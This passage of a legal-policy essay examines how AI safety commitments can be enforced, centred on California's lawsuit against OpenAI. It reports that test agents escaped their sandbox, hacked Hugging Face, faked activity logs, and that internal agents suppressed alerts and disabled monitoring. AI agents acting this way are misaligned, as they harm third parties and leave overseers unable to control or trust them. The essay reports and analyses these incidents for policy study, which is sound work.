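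The usual argument against a detailed minimum is that AI changes faster than legislators can update the law, which could leave companies running obsolete tests. The American Enterprise Institute's report calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. A minimum would go out of date more slowly if it required a qualified outside laboratory to test every new frontier model before release, let the laboratory choose the methods, and required the company to publish the laboratory's name and the date it finished. The company in the skipped-test example could no longer withdraw its commitment to test, and anyone could see whether the test had taken place. The penalty for skipping it would still have to outweigh the $50 million.

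## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face four months earlier. He relied on two laws much older than the AI industry. His allegations are unproven, but the case shows much about how an enforcer gets the power, motive, information and remedy it needs to act.

### From attack to lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. AI agents running on the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined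 the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

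Other states acted before California. A coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. The subpoena relied on consumer protection law, not on any AI or data breach statute, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

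Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit and the public benefit corporation it controls.

Bonta had reason to avoid a conflict with OpenAI because he had worked to keep the company in California. But the attack was international news, and other attorneys general were already investigating. He had also cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for safety commitments (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and doing nothing might have made that decision look careless.

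### The Unfair Competition Law

The first legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state only needs to show that it is likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI didn't mean to deceive anyone and nobody relied on its statements and lost money.

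Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it obtained improperly and surrender the profits it made from those practices. The profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI wasn't selling the experimental models. He also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

The penalty per violation is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but the total depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 failed tests counted as one, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Judges can also count misleading communications as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted brochures and instructions separately.

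By that method, if the company in the skipped-test example had sent its false promise to 200,000 customers, it could owe up to $500 million, which is the amount needed to deter it. Violations are harder to count when the promise is in a technical document on a website, because few customers may have opened it.

### Public nuisance

The second legal basis is public nuisance, an old area of law covering things like blocked roads and foul air. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows authorised public officials to have a public nuisance abated, meaning removed or brought under control.

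Abatement can be expensive. Ten California cities and counties sued three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and a judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to accept such claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it didn't think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products.

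OpenAI's tests look more like a traditional nuisance than paint or opioids do. The company did something dangerous on its own computers, and the danger spread to other people's, much as fumes spread from a factory. Harm to the public is difficult to show, because the best-known victim so far is a single company, which lost little. The state answers that any system connected to the internet could be next, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A judge would have to decide whether that danger is serious enough now to count as an interference with public rights.

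If the state wins, the most useful remedy would probably be an order about how OpenAI tests its models, such as one requiring better isolation and human monitoring. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, but the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A court order could last much longer, and OpenAI couldn't end it on its own.

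### OpenAI's assurances as evidence

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about these tests. OpenAI allegedly said that it ran them under strict control and "with constant oversight", and that its test environments were secure enough to keep models from breaking out. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

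California alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, Headwaters Wire reported. Breaking an internal policy isn't usually illegal in itself, but a written policy is good evidence that the company knew what precautions were needed. If the company also told the public it was taking those precautions, the policy helps show that the public was likely to be misled.

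California's law can therefore apply to voluntary commitments, much as the FTC's ban on deception can. OpenAI could plausibly argue that words like "robust" are too vague to be false, that its framework only described goals, or that customers choosing a chatbot don't care how the company isolates its experiments. The last argument is weaker because OpenAI spent years telling customers that it took safety seriously.

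Bonta also uses OpenAI's more candid publications against it. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the lawsuit cites both. Using them is fair, but some other companies' lawyers will respond by advising their clients to publish less.

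### Why the state didn't use its AI safety law

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception significantly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

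This was at least debatable. Mission Local also reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But it would have been hard to show that an attack that did so little damage significantly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that legislators had weakened SB 53's duty to report hacking so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his stricter 2024 bill would have covered the attack if Governor Newsom hadn't vetoed it. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the 2024 bill, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after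 its own cybersecurity incidents*).

SB 53 also forbids a company to break its own safety framework, so the reporting rules don't fully explain why Bonta sued under other laws. The allegation about missing monitoring sounds like such a violation. Yet the complaint's first page names only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute as legal bases, and its opening paragraphs mention neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Bonta's office.

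California may have relied on older laws instead of SB 53 because OpenAI could argue that SB 53 covers only the newer of its two frameworks. The older laws also offer court orders and, potentially, larger penalties. The state could still invoke SB 53 later, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

To enforce the main safety rule in the 2025 agreement, the state would need evidence that directors had considered profits when making a safety decision. In its complaint, the state makes a similar allegation, blaming a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. If Bonta obtains internal documents that support the allegation, he may be able to use them to enforce the agreement too.

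### The dispute over information

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but the state says it can't tell how serious they were because OpenAI won't provide the details.

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

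OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Four nonprofits had already sued those two companies, along with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, under the same law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But a company usually can't defend breaking an assurance by showing that its competitors did the same.

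The independent reports don't settle the dispute. OpenAI gave investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research access covering only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, which is what Bonta most needs to find out.

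The lawsuit puts him in a better position to get it, because each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. OpenAI can object that some requests are too broad or would expose trade secrets, so the process could take many months. As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer wasn't yet due.

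### Why Hugging Face hasn't sued

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI, although it is the most obvious plaintiff. It has a distinct injury that it can trace to OpenAI's agents, and records of what they did on its servers. It could try suing under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of hacking sue if they have lost at least $5,000. But the Act requires intentional access, and OpenAI would argue that it told its models to hack within a test and never meant them to leave it. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, though courts often limit claims for purely financial losses.

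Hugging Face has a weaker motive to sue. If the attack cost it $1 million (an invented figure) and it had a 50% chance of recovering that, a lawsuit costing $2 million wouldn't be worth bringing for the money. OpenAI's lawyers would also ask how the agents got in and whether better security would have stopped them. The answers could embarrass Hugging Face, which stores other people's models and data, and help any customers who wanted to sue it over the five datasets.

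Hugging Face also has a business relationship to protect, because it depends on AI developers, including OpenAI, to publish models on its platform. The two companies worked together after the attack, and the Alabama Attorney General's subpoena quotes the title of an OpenAI blog post saying they would "partner to address security incident". Hugging Face may have learned more by cooperating than it would have from a hostile OpenAI. It may also have reached a private settlement, or it may yet sue, since the federal hacking law gives it two years to do so.

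Hugging Face's restraint is reasonable, but it does little for anyone else. Even a successful lawsuit by the company might have ended with a payment and a confidentiality clause, without changing OpenAI's testing. An attorney general doesn't need OpenAI's business and can ask for changes that protect future victims.

### Florida's earlier suit

Florida sued OpenAI more than five months before California did, over a different danger. Its complaint concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT and to people hurt by those users. The state cites as examples Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot, and the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land (2026) described the claims and the money at stake.

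| | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main subject | Harm linked to ChatGPT | Attacks by agents during testing |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation |
| Legal bases | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |
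| Penalty per violation | Up to $10,000 | $2,500 from each defendant |
| Other money sought | Damages and surrender of profits | Restitution and surrender of profits |

Both states accuse OpenAI of giving false assurances about safety. Florida's case has the advantage of identifiable victims, and by November at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to Boone. But some of Florida's claims require it to prove that the chatbot helped cause particular harms, which OpenAI can contest by pointing to other influences in a person's life. California's deception claim doesn't require proof of that kind of causation.

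The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls "reckless and willful conduct". Personal liability could deter executives in a way that corporate penalties don't, because most of them would work hard to avoid paying even $1 million themselves. The effect would be smaller if the company or its insurer could reimburse them. Florida has to connect Altman's own decisions to the harm, since leading a company doesn't make someone liable for everything it does.

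### Acting before and after harm

Bonta could have brought the deception claim before July, because OpenAI's assurances, if false, were false before its agents attacked anybody. But his office took no public action over the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It may have been investigating quietly or have found the claim weak, and a case about that model might not have prevented an attack by later ones. The attack gave Bonta evidence that he could hardly have gathered from outside and made the subject much harder to ignore, but it gave him no new legal power over OpenAI's assurances.

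The nuisance claim benefited more directly. Before July, the state would have had to persuade a judge that tests on OpenAI's own computers endangered the public, and judges are reluctant to restrict a business over harm that is only possible. A real attack, along with the other losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted, makes the danger much easier to prove.

A lawsuit filed after one incident can still prevent the next, and in this case the first incident did little damage. An enforcer can't count on that, particularly with the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address. The first time somebody uses a model to help make a biological weapon, many people might die.

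In the skipped-test example, Bonta could bring the deception claim as soon as the company released the untested model while still advertising outside tests. The nuisance claim would probably fail, because the state couldn't show that the model was dangerous without something like the test the company had skipped. There would be no equivalent of Hugging Face to alert him, so someone at the company, or at the laboratory that was supposed to run the test, would have to tell him.

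## Private lawsuits in the public interest

A legislature that doesn't want to rely on public officials can let private people enforce a law. Someone who sues under such a law is called a private attorney general, because she is enforcing a public duty, whether or not she also seeks compensation for herself. The law has to give her a right to sue. It usually also sets a fixed sum as damages or a penalty, so she doesn't have to prove how much she lost. And it usually makes a losing defendant pay her legal fees, which in American courts she would otherwise pay herself.

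In the skipped-test example, a plaintiff who has a 50% chance of winning and pays her own $2 million in costs breaks even at a penalty of about $13.3 million. If the company had to repay those costs whenever she won, she would break even at about $6.7 million. Fixed damages can do more because they add up across users. If a law gave each of 500,000 users $1,000 for a skipped test, the company could owe $500 million, the amount needed to deter it. In federal court, though, most of those users would probably get nothing.

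### The federal injury requirement

The Supreme Court derives the three requirements for federal standing (injury, causation and redress) from the U.S. Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies".

Congress can't waive these requirements, as the court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A conservation group had challenged a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without first checking the effect on endangered species. Two members said they had travelled to see such animals and hoped to go back, but they had no definite plans, so the court found no imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed any person to sue, but the court ruled that Congress couldn't turn the public's interest in the government following the law into a personal right, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for enforcing the law.

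Eight years later the court was more generous to plaintiffs who lived near the pollution they were suing over. Laidlaw, a waste company, had repeatedly put more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed. Members of environmental groups said concern about the pollution kept them from enjoying the river. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), the justices accepted this as an injury, since the plaintiffs had to show harm to themselves, not to the river. Laidlaw objected that any penalty would go to the U.S. Treasury and do nothing for the plaintiffs. The court answered that penalties discourage further pollution, which helps people who use the river. That reasoning doesn't extend to violations that ended before the suit began.

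*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made fixed damages much less useful. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names matched names on a government list. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert. He sued for himself and 8,184 others under a law that offers $100 to $1,000 in damages without proof of loss, and a jury awarded the class more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false alerts. No potential creditor had seen the errors in the other 6,332 people's files. The risk of an imminent and substantial harm may justify a court order to prevent it, but the risk alone doesn't justify damages.

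Suppose Congress required outside tests of AI models and offered $1,000 to anyone who sued over a skipped one. Someone the untested model hadn't hurt would be in the same position as the 6,332. She could ask for a court order instead, but she would have to show that the danger was imminent and substantial, and the missing test would have been her best evidence. She would also have to show that the company caused the danger, even though a criminal might be the one to use the model for harm. An order to run the test would protect her only if the company could still change or withdraw the model.

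A paying customer can establish standing more easily. She can say that she paid for a tested model and got an untested one, and courts have often accepted overpayment as a concrete injury. So she can often sue over a loss of a few dollars, while someone who never bought the model can't sue over the risk that it could kill them.

The majority in *TransUnion* gave a serious reason for limiting lawsuits to people who have suffered concrete harm. Private plaintiffs aren't accountable to voters, and if anyone could sue over any violation, lawyers would set the government's enforcement priorities. But the argument assumes that officials who don't act have decided not to, when they may not know about the violation.

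### State courts and Proposition 64

The federal injury requirement doesn't bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent, but Suh and Smith (2022), in *Standing Requirements in California Law*, warn that individual statutes set their own rules about who may sue, and that these can be stricter than the federal requirement. Illinois requires an injury unless the legislature has said who may sue and on what conditions, according to a case summary on Casemine, a legal research site. A state that wants uninjured people to be able to enforce an AI law should therefore say so in the law.

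Even then, state courts may turn away people who haven't been injured. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores*, a job applicant complained of improper disclosures about a background check. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had no concrete injury, so he sued in a California court and lost there too. The privacy group EPIC argued that the state court had wrongly borrowed the stricter federal approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Litigation Whack-a-Mole* goes further than the state court did, arguing that the Constitution stops uninjured people from bringing federal claims in any court. That theory wouldn't obviously affect duties created by state law.

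Until 2004, California also let anyone sue under its Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf, even if they had lost nothing and had never dealt with the business. A Beverly Hills firm, the Trevor Law Group, used this to demand settlements from large numbers of auto repair shops over minor violations. Its lawyers gave up their licences in 2003 while facing disciplinary charges. Goldberg and Hansen's paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, describes other suits, against car dealers who wrote "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate" and nail salons that used one bottle of polish on several customers.

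In November 2004 about 59% of California voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice they are suing over. Attorneys general don't have to meet this requirement, which is one reason Bonta could sue OpenAI without finding a customer who had lost money. Advocacy groups can sometimes meet it, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverted to fighting an unfair practice, as long as it didn't spend that time on the lawsuit itself. The four nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in 2026 may need to rely on that ruling.

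### Citizen suits against polluters

The Clean Water Act lets people sue a polluter whose violation harms or may harm them. They must first give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice. Penalties go to the Treasury, but the court can order the polluter to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

People use this right fairly often. James May, a law professor, counted about 4,400 notices under federal environmental laws between 1995 and 2002, and 315 court orders that the parties had agreed to under the Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act alone. The cases can be slow. Two groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, and an appeals court upheld a $14.25 million penalty in December 2024.

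Water pollution suits work partly because polluters have to measure their discharges and file the results with the government, where anyone can read them. A plaintiff can often prove her case from the company's own reports. Plaintiffs could use SB 53's reports on new AI models the same way if companies had to state clearly which laboratory tested a model and when.

In the *Laidlaw* case, the trial judge found that the company had gained $1,092,581 by breaking its mercury limit, but set the penalty at $405,800. He thought this was enough because Laidlaw would also have to pay both sides' lawyers.

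### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue to enforce it in state court, even if they haven't been injured, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty, which can reach $2,500 a day for each violation.

By the early 2020s, private enforcers were sending more than 3,000 notices a year. In 2017 they reached 688 settlements worth about $26 million, by the state attorney general's count, and about three quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs. If the purpose is to change what companies do rather than to compensate people, a better measure than where the money goes is whether companies use fewer dangerous chemicals. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley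 interviewed people at 32 businesses and reported in 2025 that most had reformulated products because of the law. But companies also post warnings where there is hardly any danger, because a sign is cheaper than a lawsuit, and customers learn to ignore the warnings.

Proposition 65 deals with missing information by shifting the burden of proof. A plaintiff can buy a product, send it to a laboratory, and show that it exposes people to a listed chemical. The business must then prove that the exposure is low enough to need no warning. Similarly, once a plaintiff had shown that an AI company had published no laboratory report, a law could require the company to prove that the test took place. Companies might respond by buying cheap, meaningless tests, much as a business might put a warning on every product.

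### The Private Attorneys General Act

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which took effect in 2004, lets employees sue for penalties that the state could otherwise collect for labor law violations, such as missed breaks and unpaid overtime. An employee sues on behalf of her colleagues as well as herself, and most of the penalty goes to the state, so these cases closely resemble suits brought in the government's name.

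The state had far too few inspectors, and in 2016 its labor agency estimated that it had investigated fewer than 1% of the notices it received. Employees and their lawyers filed about 7,800 notices in 2023. The cases brought in money and improved some practices, but when officials reviewed 1,546 settlements from the two years to mid-2018, they gave three quarters of them poor grades because the lawyers had often failed to fully protect the workers and the state.

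In 2024 business groups agreed to withdraw a ballot measure that would have replaced the act, in return for a reform. An employee must now generally have suffered each kind of violation she sues over. Employers who had taken all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pay at most 15% of the usual penalty, and those who take them within 60 days afterwards pay at most 30%. Workers' share of penalties rose from 25% to 35%. Notices still increased in 2024, to about 9,500, but some came before the reform, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the reform worked.

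| | Clean Water Act | Proposition 65 | PAGA since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People whom a violation harms or may harm | Anyone | An employee who suffered the violation |
| Notice before suing | 60 days | 60 days | Usually 65 days |
| When the government has priority | If it is already "diligently prosecuting" | If it is already "diligently prosecuting" | If the labor agency takes up the case |
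| Chance to fix the violation | No suit over violations that are fully past | Only for a few kinds of missing warning | For many violations, with lower penalties for reasonable steps |
| Where the penalty goes | U.S. Treasury | 75% to the state, 25% to the plaintiff | 65% to the state, 35% to employees |
| Who reviews settlements | A judge, after the Justice Department has 45 days to comment | A judge, if the plaintiff has filed suit; the attorney general can object | A judge, with a copy to the labor agency |

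### Designs that limit abuse

A notice period lets the government take over an important case and lets a company correct an honest mistake. Giving the government priority also prevents two penalties for the same breach, but a company can misuse that priority. When Laidlaw received its notice, it asked South Carolina's environmental agency to sue it. They settled for $100,000 on the last day of the 60 days. The trial judge still let the citizens' suit go ahead, because the law blocks such a suit only if the government is prosecuting diligently. An AI law would need the same condition, particularly in a state that wants to keep its AI companies.

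A right to cure works well for a report with a missing page but badly for the skipped test. The test takes two months, so the company could release its model on time, wait for a notice, finish the test within 60 days and owe nothing. It would keep its head start and most of the $50 million. A better rule would order the late test and still penalize the delay, but less heavily for companies that had made a real effort to comply.

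Judges need to review settlements because both sides may prefer one that does little for the public. A plaintiff's lawyer wants fees, and the company wants the case to end. Under Proposition 65, a judge reviews a settlement only after the plaintiff has filed suit, so the parties can avoid review by settling earlier. In AI cases, the judge should ask whether the company has run the test, and the settlement should be public.

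### Injured people and broken commitments

Someone already hurt by a model can sue for negligence, arguing that the company failed to take reasonable care, so she doesn't need a new right to sue. If the company broke a safety commitment, that may help her prove her case.

According to Lawfare, courts often treat a defendant's violation of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the law was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. SB 53 would be of limited help because it is aimed at catastrophes. If a criminal used the untested model to empty a woman's bank account, the company would answer that the law wasn't written to prevent ordinary theft.

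She could still use the promise itself as evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because courts look at standards and customs when they decide what counts as reasonable care. Judges don't usually treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, since that would punish companies for aiming high. But a jury can infer from the promise that the company knew about the danger and thought a test was worthwhile.

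Nor can the company excuse itself by showing that its competitors skip tests too. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the cost of the lost cargo and found the owners at fault. Courts later put the idea as a formula, in which a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the test would have cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Then P × L is $100 million, twice the $50 million the test would have cost, so skipping it was negligent.

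The plaintiff also has to prove that the test would have prevented her own loss, which may be the hardest part of the case.

### Investors

False statements about safety can also cost investors money, which gives them standing. An investor who sues for securities fraud must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that she lost money when the truth came out. If the shares trade in a busy market, courts presume that she relied on the statement through the share price, so she doesn't need to have read the safety framework. A company can also be liable for a false statement in the documents it files when it first sells shares to the public, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

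As more AI companies list their shares, these suits could become one of the larger financial reasons to keep a safety commitment. If the company in the skipped-test example were worth $500 billion, a 0.1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $500 million. Damages would be smaller, because only people who bought shares while the false statement inflated the price could recover, but they could still far exceed a $1 million penalty under SB 53.

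The wording of a commitment also affects a company's legal exposure. "An outside laboratory tests every model" is a statement of fact, which becomes false if the company skips a test. "We intend to test every model" is a statement about the future, and federal law gives companies some protection for such statements if they include proper warnings. That protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

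The lawsuits over BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggest caution about relying on investors to enforce safety commitments. Investors who had bought shares before the 2010 explosion said BP had misled them about its safety procedures. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a class, because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the real risk. It did allow a class action by investors who had bought after the explosion and said BP had understated the size of the spill. BP settled with them for $175 million. In the skipped-test example, investors might not care about the missing test, or might even welcome an early release. In that case the share price wouldn't fall, and they would have no claim.

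### The Progressive Policy Institute's case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen argue that states should leave the enforcement of AI rules to public officials and reserve private suits for people with real injuries. They say private lawyers look for technical errors that they can multiply into huge claims, while officials investigate first and can choose a proportionate response. The AI safety laws in New York and Illinois roughly follow their recommendation.

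Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without proper consent. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Goldberg and Hansen report 9 cases in the year before the ruling and 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced a potential $17 billion claim because 9,500 employees had scanned their fingerprints at work. Landes and Posner predicted this kind of over-enforcement, and an AI law that awarded damages for each user or each conversation would create the same risk.

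But White Castle eventually settled for about $9.4 million, and in 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery instead of one for every scan. The paper also contrasts an average payout of $506 per plaintiff with $11.5 million for the lawyers, which compares one person's payout with the fees for a whole case. If 30,000 people each received $506, they would get about $15 million in total.

In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric privacy law, which dates from 2009. He brought the first case under it in 2022, against Meta, seven years after private plaintiffs in Illinois had sued the company over the same kind of face recognition. Texas won $1.4 billion, more than twice the $650 million Illinois settlement, but it might not have sued at all if the Illinois plaintiffs hadn't sued first.

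The paper's account of California's experience is less reliable. It says that private lawyers multiplied violations by a fixed fine, but under the Unfair Competition Law only public prosecutors could collect civil penalties. It also lists a suit over the length of Subway's sandwiches among those that led voters to pass Proposition 64 in 2004, though the article it cites is from 2013. Goldberg and Hansen both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, which helps explain their choice of examples but doesn't make them wrong.

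They also cite Bonta's report that companies fixed the problem in 75% of cases where his office sent a notice under California's privacy law. That is decent evidence that notices work, but the law can require notice before private suits too. The claim that existing law already protects injured people is largely true, but it doesn't address a skipped test that hasn't injured anyone. In that case, the paper leaves enforcement entirely to an official who may never hear about the skipped test.

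### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill makes developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove that a company had been careless. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

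Victims could sue alone or as a class, and would have six years to do so from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt. The state attorney general could also sue, for up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm was to critical infrastructure.

The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a summary of the bill, argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when only a few laboratories have the evidence. This is a good argument, and strict liability removes the need to prove negligence. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult if terrorists had also used textbooks and their own expertise.

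Under the bill, nobody could sue for damages over a skipped test that had hurt no one, but the threat of liability might still persuade the company to run the test. With the figures above, skipping it saves $50 million but adds $100 million to the company's expected liability. That assumes the company could pay $10 billion in damages. If it had only $2 billion, skipping the test would add only $20 million to its expected liability, so it would skip the test. Bankruptcy protects a company most in the disasters that the bill is about, which is why proposals like this often include compulsory insurance, though this bill does not.

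The bill has other weaknesses. It would override clauses that force users into private arbitration, but federal law protects those clauses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia rule that had barred them in injury cases against nursing homes. People who never accepted a company's terms wouldn't have this problem. The drafting is also awkward, because the bill gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm" but defines that harm by what happens to many people at once.

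The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), may be more useful for the skipped test. It has no threshold of 100 deaths. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable "in scope, rigor, and independence". Developers would have to keep their test records for at least six years, and if a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. The woman with the empty bank account could ask for the laboratory's report, and the company's failure to produce one could count against it.

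### A suit against safety cooperation

Private plaintiffs don't always want AI companies to be more careful. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

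The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals the same day. Amodei had suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one.

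The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything. Asking the government for regulation is generally lawful, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to it. If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The justices held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

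Antitrust law gives private plaintiffs financial incentives and access to court that AI safety laws mostly don't. They can recover three times their loss, plus legal fees. If 20 million subscribers each proved a loss of $5, the companies would owe $300 million in damages, or 300 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A subscriber who says she is getting less for her $20 a month is claiming a clear financial injury, so she can get into federal court far more easily than someone who fears what an untested model might do.

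The threat could discourage useful commitments as well as harmful ones. If several developers agreed that none would release a model before an outside test, each release might come two months later, and a subscriber could make the same complaint. A company that makes the promise on its own is much less likely to face an antitrust suit, but it bears the whole $50 million cost of the delay while its competitors go ahead. Legislators could remove the conflict by requiring the test themselves, because a company that obeys a law hasn't made an agreement with its rivals.

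## Suing on the government's behalf

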